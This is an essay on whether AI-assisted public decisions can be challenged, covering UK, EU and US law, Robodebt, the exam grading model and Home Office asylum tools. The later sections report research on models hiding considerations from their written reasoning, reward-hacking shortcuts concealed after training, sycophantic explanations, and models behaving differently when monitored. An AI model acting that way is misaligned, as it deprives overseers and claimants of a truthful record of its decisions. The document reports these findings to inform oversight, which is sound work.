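Ranking 35 pupils takes more judgement than entering data, and the order affected who got which grade. But teachers ranked their pupils before the model ran and could not change its grades, so the claim that a person decided them looks weak for large classes. In the smallest classes the school's own grade stood, so a pupil in a large mathematics class and a very small Latin class could have received one automated decision and one human one. Ofqual might also have argued that legislation authorised the process, but that would have led back to the question of whether pupils had adequate safeguards, including a proper appeal.

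### Britain's rules since February 2026

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since replaced Article 22 in Britain with Articles 22A to 22D, which took full effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards", and notes that the new rules do not apply to earlier decisions. While the bill was before Parliament, Summers (2025), in *For AI to serve the public, we need comprehensive reform*, objected that it would weaken an already imperfect backstop.

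Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Article 22B keeps tight restrictions on automated decisions that use sensitive data. Most others are now lawful in principle if the organisation provides the four safeguards in Article 22C:

- It must give people information about the decisions it has taken about them.
- It must let them make representations.
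- It must let them obtain human intervention.
- It must let them contest the decision.

Article 22D lets a minister make regulations, with Parliament's approval, about what does or doesn't count as meaningful human involvement. A future government could declare that a particular kind of sign-off is enough. The test for the intelligence services is already looser. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives a person no opportunity to accept, reject or influence the result, so a decision would seem to fall outside that category even if nobody used the opportunity.

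For everyone else, the ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), proposes a demanding test. A reviewer should be able to influence the outcome and have the authority to alter it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. The review has to happen before the decision takes effect and in every case, because spot checks leave some people with no review. The organisation should record how the reviewer was involved. The ICO closed its consultation on the draft on 29 May.

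One passage in the draft could help an agency that copied Robodebt. It suggests that a system may not be making its own decision if it only applies a simple rule set by a person, as when a shop's software rejects a type of payment card. An agency might argue that dividing by 26 is also a simple rule. But comparing someone's tax record with their reported income, and concluding that they owe money, is probably an evaluation of personal information. It would be odd if the crudest systems were the most likely to escape the safeguards.

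A larger gap is that Article 22C does not apply when a human is meaningfully involved, even if the software strongly influenced the outcome. The article gives someone refused a visa by software alone the right to be told about the decision-making and to contest it, but gives neither right to someone refused by an official who conscientiously weighed a risk score. British courts also do not have to follow *SCHUFA*, because the CJEU decided it after Britain had left the EU.

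### A duty to ask whether the tool works

Decisions in that gap are still open to judicial review. Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that judges can apply public bodies' existing duty to take reasonable steps to inform themselves before they decide.

The rule takes its name from a 1976 case about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. The council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensives, but after an election the new council decided to keep them. That meant selecting pupils before the school year began, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The education secretary thought the new plan unreasonable and ordered the council to return to the original one. Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister knew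 about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could manage a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

Huq argues that an official who relies on an AI recommendation should inquire into the system as well as the facts of the case. The official, or the public body behind them, would need to know whether the system suits this kind of decision and how reliable it is. Both depend on the system's training data, design and testing, which aren't in a person's case file. The more heavily officials rely on the recommendation, the more they would need to find out about the system.

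This could turn a challenge to one decision into a challenge to the whole system, since a body that never checked its software has made the same omission in every case. *AI in local decision making*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, cites *Tameside* and warns councils that they may struggle to defend a decision if they can't explain where its key inputs came from or how good they were.

But courts seldom enforce the duty strictly. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a dispute over where to rebury King Richard III, the High Court held that it is mainly for the public body to decide how far to inquire. A judge will intervene only if no reasonable body could have thought it had the information it needed, not merely because more inquiries would have been sensible. This is the irrationality test again. An agency that had read the developer's own accuracy study might pass this test, even if an independent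 test would have exposed a serious fault.

Paul Craig, whose administrative law textbook Huq discusses, doubts that this standard is enough. He argues that the duty should be more demanding where AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer review where it puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk. Huq replies that the present test can meet these concerns, because what a rational official needs to know depends on the circumstances. In *Balajigari*, a 2019 immigration case, the Court of Appeal held that the wider an official's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information.

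Huq's version is easier for a judge to adopt because it needs no new test. Craig's would make more difference where an agency did some checking but too little. Neither would have been much use against the exam model, since Ofqual had tested it, knew its main faults and used it anyway. Both would have been more useful against Robodebt, because officials did not find out what people had earned in each fortnight, even though the department's own analysis had shown that averaging nearly always gave a different figure from a manual calculation.

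An agency that loses on this ground can also carry out the missing tests and make the same decision again. The police in *Bridges* lost for a similar failure to inquire, but under the equality duty. That duty doesn't cover faults unrelated to race, sex or similar characteristics, so claimants have to rely on *Tameside* for those.

### How far people follow the advice

Whether these gaps matter depends on how often officials correct the software. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice without checking it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review of research from aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people are especially likely to skip the check when other tasks also need their attention. An official with a long queue of cases is in that position.

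Results from experiments with government-style decisions are less alarming. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* describes three Dutch studies by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, with 2,854 participants between February 2020 and February 2021. In the first, people played school board members deciding whether to renew teachers' contracts. They read an evaluation of each teacher and saw a number predicting the teacher's future performance. Some believed the number came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, and the third study found the same among civil servants.

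This does not prove that civil servants examine algorithmic advice carefully, because they may defer too readily to experts as well. The third study also took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, when Dutch officials had unusual reason to be wary.

Language models can supply a fluent argument along with a score, and *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* suggests that this makes advice more credible. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted strangers' incomes and whether defendants would reoffend, with recommendations from an AI model and written analyses from a language model. An algorithm chose which analyses each person saw, which led to more accurate decisions and helped people judge when to rely on the recommendation. But the algorithm worked by steering people towards a target decision, so an agency that only wanted its officials to agree with the software could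 presumably use the same technique.

Experiments also tend to give people prompt feedback, which officials lack. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) analyses 263 final decisions by American volunteers, each advised by either GPT-5 or another person without knowing which. The volunteers first answered four practice questions with feedback. The adviser argued for the right answer on either all four or only two, so the volunteers had a chance to learn how far to trust it. A judge who sends someone to prison because of a high score never finds out whether that person would have reoffended if released.

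How researchers run a trial can also affect how much people defer to a tool. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which a judge becomes more responsive to a risk tool's recommendations as she sees them in a larger share of her cases. If that is right, a trial in which judges see recommendations in only some cases will understate the tool's influence when they see them in every case.

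The best evidence from real workplaces in these sources concerns private employers. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* examines how companies used software that scores job applicants. Most companies said the scores only supported their managers' decisions, but the regulator often saw signs that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring applicants. In one case study, a manager trained to review everyone concentrated on applicants marked green and only glanced at those marked red before rejecting them. The regulator classed the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager had clicked the button to reject those applicants.

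So one process can produce both kinds of decision, and the people who most need a careful review may be the least likely to get one. The Home Office's visa tool used the same three colours. Officials approved almost half of the applications it marked red, which suggests that they did not simply follow the rating, though it doesn't show how carefully they read the files.

### What would show that a review was real

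The obvious figure to ask for is the override rate, the share of cases in which reviewers don't follow the software's recommendation. ICO's *Human review* says organisations should log every override and the reasons for it. A rate near zero over thousands of cases is a warning sign, but it could also mean the software is very accurate.

The override rate is more informative when someone also checks which recommendations were wrong. Suppose a tool gives yes-or-no recommendations in 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong, and two reviewers separately review all the cases and override 50 each. The first overrides only wrong recommendations, which halves the errors to 50. The second picks cases at random, so she corrects about 5 errors and adds about 45, leaving about 140. Both have an override rate of 5%, but the second reviewer's decisions contain more errors than the software's recommendations did.

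Agreement is also hard to interpret because it doesn't show whether the score persuaded the official or he would have reached the same view without it, a problem that arose in *Loomis*. An agency can distinguish the two by withholding the recommendation in a random sample of cases and comparing the outcomes with those in other cases, or by having reviewers write down a provisional view before they see the recommendation. It can also plant false recommendations to see whether reviewers object, which the ICO calls mystery shopping.

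Time per case is simpler to measure. An official who has to clear 200 files in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each, hardly enough to read it. Robodebt sent as many letters in a week as the department had previously done reviews in a year, so no realistic number of officers could have checked each debt in the old way.

Reviewers also need the right documents. SyRI's analysts could at least see the decoded records of the people they assessed. Someone reviewing an exam grade in 2020 had no exam script to read, and someone reviewing an averaged debt needed payslips that Centrelink often did not have. Without these documents, more time or authority would not have helped a reviewer work out the correct grade or debt.

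An agency may not want a real review. Idaho's department abolished its review of care budgets after staff had raised most of those they reconsidered.

Agencies hold nearly all of this evidence, so the result may again depend on which side has the burden of proof. The regulator has for some years advised that reviewers should not "routinely" apply a system's recommendation, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). If a British agency has to show that its reviewers did more than routinely apply recommendations, missing logs will count against it.

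## What would make decisions by advanced AI contestable?

A decision shaped by a language model would be contestable if the agency kept enough records of each case to run it again, had to prove that the system worked, and let outsiders check a random sample of results. None of the agencies described so far met all three conditions.

Language models add new difficulties to the ones Eric Loomis faced. Anyone could repeat Robodebt's division by 26, and Ofqual's formula gave the same answer each time for the same data. A language model builds its answer word by word from patterns learned in training, rather than applying a fixed formula to a claim. This process often includes some randomness, so the model can give different answers to the same question. The developer may replace the model before an appeal is heard. The model can also write fluent reasons that don't show how it reached the result.

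### Asylum interviews in Britain

The Home Office uses two language-model tools when it decides asylum claims. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) explains that in July 2025 every caseworker deciding claims received a policy search tool. A second tool, introduced in April 2026, summarises the transcript of a claimant's interview for the official deciding the claim.

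Asylum claimants can correct the interview record but can't see the summary. The Home Office also doesn't tell them that it has used AI, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, which reports a six-month investigation by the digital rights campaigners Open Rights Group. The group's *New report* adds that officials routinely cite national security when they refuse requests for information about AI in the immigration system.

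The Home Office checked 203 summaries, and 45 (22%) failed. If the 203 were chosen at random, the true failure rate is probably between 16% and 28%. The Home Office has not published the form its checkers used, so outsiders can't tell whether a failed summary misspelled a town or left out the reason someone fled. Open Rights Group found that the error rate was higher than in the pilot, and that Home Office experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July.

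A Home Office spokesperson said trained caseworkers make the asylum decisions and use the AI tools only to navigate interview records and policy information, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). Wisconsin defended COMPAS similarly. A caseworker can still read the full interview transcript, but the AI summary saves time only if she doesn't. An Open Rights Group campaigner said the borders inspector had asked for more information while choosing next year's inspections.

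No published government document names the model, and other accounts differ. Illingworth says Open Rights Group describes both tools as built on GPT-4o, whereas Bot Mutiny refers to GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model. Illingworth reconstructed the unpublished instructions and ran them a hundred times to show how the summary changes, but a reconstruction can't show what the real tool did in anyone's case.

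The other documented use is DOGE's screening of humanities grants with ChatGPT in April 2025. The grant recipients won because DOGE had no authority to end the grants. An asylum claimant would find that argument harder to make, since the Home Office has the power to decide asylum claims.

### Why a model's reasons may not help

An agency could require the model to explain each recommendation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, gives several reasons to doubt such explanations. A model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about how that process worked. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer. And the model's tendency to please the user may lead it to produce a coherent but misleading account.

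Other evidence shows that models' explanations carry real information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had other models predict a model's behavior with and without its explanations. The explanations improved the predictions for every model tested, and for the best models they cut the errors by about a third. But a claimant can't tell whether the explanation she was given is one of the misleading ones.

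Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and an official might hope to use this as a record of how the model reached its conclusion. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has found that such records are becoming less dependable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report for the institute that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

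One test measured how hard a maths problem a model could solve without writing down any working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words.

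These tests used maths problems and explicit instructions, and AISI gave no figure for how often models leave things out in ordinary use. But many benefit claims probably take less thought than a 40-minute competition problem, so a model could decide such a claim without writing down the consideration that settled it.

Training can make a model's written reasoning a less complete record of how it reached its answer. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's October 2026 safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model. Google analysed a small training run to estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts, meaning ways of scoring well without doing the task properly, became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did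 not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The run was small and not part of any model that Google released. Still, an agency could accidentally cause the same problem by training a model never to mention a claimant's nationality when giving reasons. The model might stop using nationality, or it might only stop mentioning it, and its reasons would look the same either way.

Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI must not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it. The practical lesson for a government agency is to judge a model mainly by testing what it does.

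### What the earlier cases require

The earlier cases suggest nine requirements.

| Requirement | Case that supports it |
|---|---|
| Publish the legal authority for the system before launch | Robodebt: lawyers warned that averaging might not fit the law, and the Cabinet papers left this out |
| Tell people when software has influenced their case | SyRI: a person could be on the risk register for two years without knowing |
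| Store the model version, instructions and inputs for each decision | Roberts: the DWP needed four attempts to explain its own process to the court |
| Let people rerun their case with facts changed | Loomis: he could check his answers but not how they affected his score |
| Let independent experts test the system | Idaho: the claimants' investigation showed that the department had built its tool from 733 of 3,512 records |
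| Let organisations sue | SyRI: the two individual claimants had no standing, but four organisations did |
| Make the agency prove that the system works | Loomis and SyRI: secrecy hurt whichever side had the burden of proof |
| Suspend the harm during an appeal | Arkansas: a court order protected the claimants' care hours while their case continued |
| Publish tribunal losses and act on them | Robodebt: a tribunal rejected averaging in March 2017, and the scheme ran until November 2019 |

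Keeping a record is harder with a language model than with older software. The agency has to store the exact version of the model, its settings and instructions, every document it searched, and its output. If the model runs on a company's computers, the agency also needs a contract that keeps the old version available, or it may be impossible to rerun the case even with a complete record.

Some of the other requirements need limits. Suspending a decision while it is challenged works best for debts and benefit cuts, where the agency can usually recover the money later if it was right, although some people won't be able to repay it. A court could hardly release every convicted defendant until a dispute about a risk score was over. The agency's burden of proof should also be limited to showing that it tested the system on cases like the claimant's and found it reliable, which it can do once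 for many cases.

Publishing the legal authority for decisions would have helped most against Robodebt, because officials would have had to name a provision that let them average people's wages, and none existed. It would do little about a model that is lawful but inaccurate.

### The right to rerun a case

Stewart proposes "counterfactual interrogation", in which a person who receives an adverse decision would have 30 days to request access to a test copy of the system. She could change facts in her own file and see whether the result changed, without learning how the software worked internally. The agency would have to use the version that had decided her case. If it had not kept that version, the law would presume in her favour.

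In Stewart's invented example, a 58-year-old engineer scores 0.42 on a hiring test with a pass mark of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. This gives her grounds for an appeal, and the employer then has to justify the difference, although the higher score does not prove unlawful discrimination.

The proposal also addresses the judge's statement that the score had made no difference, which defeated Loomis's challenge. Under Stewart's rule, officials could not end the matter by saying that a person had independently reached the same conclusion. They would have to explain why the score had so much influence on the decision or, if it had none, why they used the tool at all.

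Three of the four main cases show what people could learn by rerunning a decision with different inputs. Loomis could have halved the number of arrests on his form and seen whether his scores changed. Deanna Amato could have entered her actual fortnightly pay and seen a debt of A$2,924.28 fall to A$1.48. A pupil in a large class could not have entered her own work, because the grading model did not use it, but she might have raised her grade by entering a different school.

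Reruns are harder to allow for fraud-detection systems such as SyRI, because a fraudster could use them to learn how to avoid detection. For these systems, Stewart would give only licensed representatives access to reruns, and only after a delay. A resident would still have to know that the system had flagged her before she could seek a rerun through a representative.

Stewart's plan only partly solves the problem of randomness. Suppose a language model recommends refusing a claim in 60 runs out of 100, but in only 30 out of 100 when the claimant's nationality is changed. That is strong evidence that nationality matters. With ten runs of each version, the same rates would give six refusals against three, which could easily be chance. Stewart would allow 50 test runs per decision, which is enough to check several facts if the software always gives the same score. With a model this variable,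 50 runs might not show whether even one fact mattered. The agency would have to allow more runs or pay an independent body to do them.

Some of Stewart's evidence suggests that being able to test a decision helps challengers more than having it explained. Among finished cases in which challengers had access to evidence, they succeeded 92% to 94% of the time, whether the organisation had explained its decision well, badly or not at all. Four challengers received detailed explanations but had no access to evidence, and all four lost. Four cases is a very small sample, however, and one person classified all the cases.

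### Five ways a challenge can fail

Stewart divides the obstacles to a challenge into five kinds. They can occur together, as the four main cases show.

| Kind of failure | Loomis | SyRI | Robodebt | Exam grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity: the person does not know why the decision was made | Partly: he saw his scores and answers | Yes: few people knew they had been flagged | For some: Amato did not know she had a debt | No, once Ofqual published the formula |
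| Explanation without evidence: she cannot check the reason | Yes | Yes | For people without old payslips | Yes: there was no exam script |
| Evidence without a forum: nobody will hear the challenge | No | For the two individual claimants | No | Mostly: only schools could appeal against the model's grade |
| A forum without standards: nobody knows what would win | Partly: judges could consider a score but not depend on it | No | No | For mock appeals, whose rules lasted a few hours |
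| Standards without remedies: winning corrects nothing | Not reached, since he lost | Partly: the State did not have to destroy its data | No for the individual, yes for the scheme | No |

The second kind of obstacle explains Loomis's defeat well. It was the main one in about three-quarters of Stewart's 168 cases, though people who face one of the other four may never get as far as a lawsuit.

Stewart's scheme explains Robodebt less well. Recipients who went to the tribunal had evidence, a forum, a legal standard and a remedy, and many of them won, but Centrelink kept using the method on everyone else. Stewart acknowledges that his proposal deals with individual challenges, not system-wide faults. It therefore needs the last requirement in the earlier table, a duty to act on tribunal losses.

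SyRI doesn't fit the pattern either, because its challengers won without evidence about the model, but Stewart classifies it as a case with full access. Moving it to the group with no access would raise that group's success rate from 1 in 11 to 2 in 12. This hardly changes the overall pattern, but the case shows that shifting the burden of proof can sometimes substitute for disclosure.

### Why appeals miss most errors

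Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year with a language model and 4% of them are wrong. If 5% of the people with wrong decisions appeal, and all of them win, the numbers are:

- Wrong decisions: 100,000 × 0.04 = 4,000
- Errors corrected on appeal: 4,000 × 0.05 = 200
- Errors that nobody challenges: 3,800

Nobody can work out an agency's error rate from appeals without knowing how many people with wrong decisions did not appeal. An agency could truthfully report that it lost 200 appeals out of 100,000 decisions, which suggests an error rate of 0.2%. But the same 200 successful appeals would be consistent with 1,000 errors if 20% of the people affected appealed, or 10,000 errors if only 2% did.

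A random audit can estimate the error rate. If the true rate is 4%, independent reviewers who recheck 1,000 decisions should find about 40 errors. The standard error, which measures how much the result would vary from one sample to another, is √(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 1,000), or about 0.6 percentage points. The usual 95% range extends about twice that on either side, from roughly 2.8% to 5.2%. Across 100,000 decisions, that means 2,800 to 5,200 wrong ones, most of them unknown to the agency.

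The audit would correct decisions for only about 40 people, fewer than the appeals would, so an agency needs both. Its main use is to show whether the agency should reopen everyone's case. The Dutch government learned from a random check of this kind how rarely it had been justified in labelling parents malicious or grossly negligent.

A simple random sample can miss a problem that affects a small group. If 2,000 of 100,000 people speak a language the model handles badly, a sample of 1,000 will include only about 20 of them. Auditors should therefore take extra cases from groups they have reason to worry about. They also need the original documents, because an auditor who reads only the model's summary of an asylum interview can't tell what the summary left out.

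### What European and American rules require

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, classes many of these uses as high-risk, including AI that helps authorities grant or reclaim benefits, evaluate students, estimate the risk of reoffending or examine asylum claims. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most such systems. They must identify who will be affected, what harm could follow, who will oversee the system and how people can complain, and they must notify a supervisory authority of the results.

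Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only to decisions that are based on the system's output and significantly affect the person, including decisions made by an official. It covers some cases that Article 22 of the GDPR does not.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for both articles. Amendments known as the digital omnibus postpone the main duties for these high-risk systems, including Article 27, until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act, but it relies on the same definition of high-risk, so people may not be able to make much use of it before then. The Act also gives public authorities until August 2030 to make many older systems comply.

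US federal guidance relies more on agencies to police themselves. In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect. Agencies had a year to introduce minimum practices for these systems, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring and trained human oversight. People affected should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these practices.

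The memorandum dropped a 2024 requirement to notify people when AI contributed to an adverse decision. An appeal is of limited use to someone who doesn't know AI was involved. The memorandum also applies only to federal agencies, so it would not have covered COMPAS in Wisconsin, the care algorithms in Arkansas and Idaho, or the teacher scores in Houston.

Measured against the nine requirements, the European rules are stronger on telling people about the system, while the American rules are more explicit about testing and appeals. Neither set gives people the right to rerun their own cases. The EU Act requires agencies to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, which is too short for some disputes, such as those over Robodebt, where people received letters asking about wages from up to five years earlier.

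Robodebt might have fallen outside both sets of rules. The EU Act generally excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, and dividing annual income by 26 is such a rule. Neither set applies to the British asylum tools.

### Objections

The first objection is that there may be too many appeals to handle. *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Boughey, 2026) reports that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. If a model can write an appeal in a minute, far more than 5% of people may appeal.

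Stewart expects modest demand for test access. Americans dispute about 8 million credit reports a year, equivalent to 4% of people who use credit, at a cost of $5 to $10 each. He estimates that test access would add a single-digit percentage to the cost of running a system. His estimates are probably too low for asylum or disability claims, where disputes take much longer to resolve than a wrong entry on a credit report. The credit figures also date from when people had to write their own complaints.

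An audit is easier to budget for because its cost doesn't depend on how many people complain. If rechecking a file takes half a day, 1,000 files take 500 working days, or a little over two years of one person's time. That is a small expense for an agency that makes 100,000 decisions a year. An agency that skips the audit risks a loss like that of Robodebt, which cost more than twice what it recovered.

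People might also use test access to game the system. Stewart argues that 50 runs are far too few to map a complex model's decisions, and points out that American civil rights groups have sent matched pairs of testers to landlords since 1968 without leading to such gaming. But he accepts that people could pool their results. With a language model, advisers might learn that certain phrases make a claim more persuasive and put them in every application. The agency would at least find out that its model was responding to phrasing.

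Agencies and their suppliers could cheat too, for example by providing a test copy that behaves better than the real system. Stewart compares this to carmakers' fraud in emissions tests and suggests unannounced inspections and penalties. AISI found that advanced models sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them. Testers should therefore make test files look like ordinary cases and compare the results with real decisions.

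The hardest objection is that agencies may also use AI to judge the appeals. With hundreds of thousands of cases waiting, many people could be better off with a quick answer from a machine than a careful one in three years. A language model might also read the whole file when a tired official would not.

The second model may make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose all 200 people in the earlier example are right to appeal. A human reviewer who catches 90% of errors corrects 180 decisions. A copy of the original model that repeats its mistake four times out of five corrects only 40, and the other 160 people now have two decisions against them. A model from a different company might do better, but companies train their models on much of the same text, so its errors would not be fully independent of the first model's.

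One compromise is to let AI grant appeals but not reject them. People with obvious errors in their files would get quick corrections, and a human reviewer would decide every appeal the model didn't grant, starting from the original evidence. The agency would pay for some appeals that the model granted wrongly, and it could estimate how many by auditing a random sample of all the appeals the model granted.
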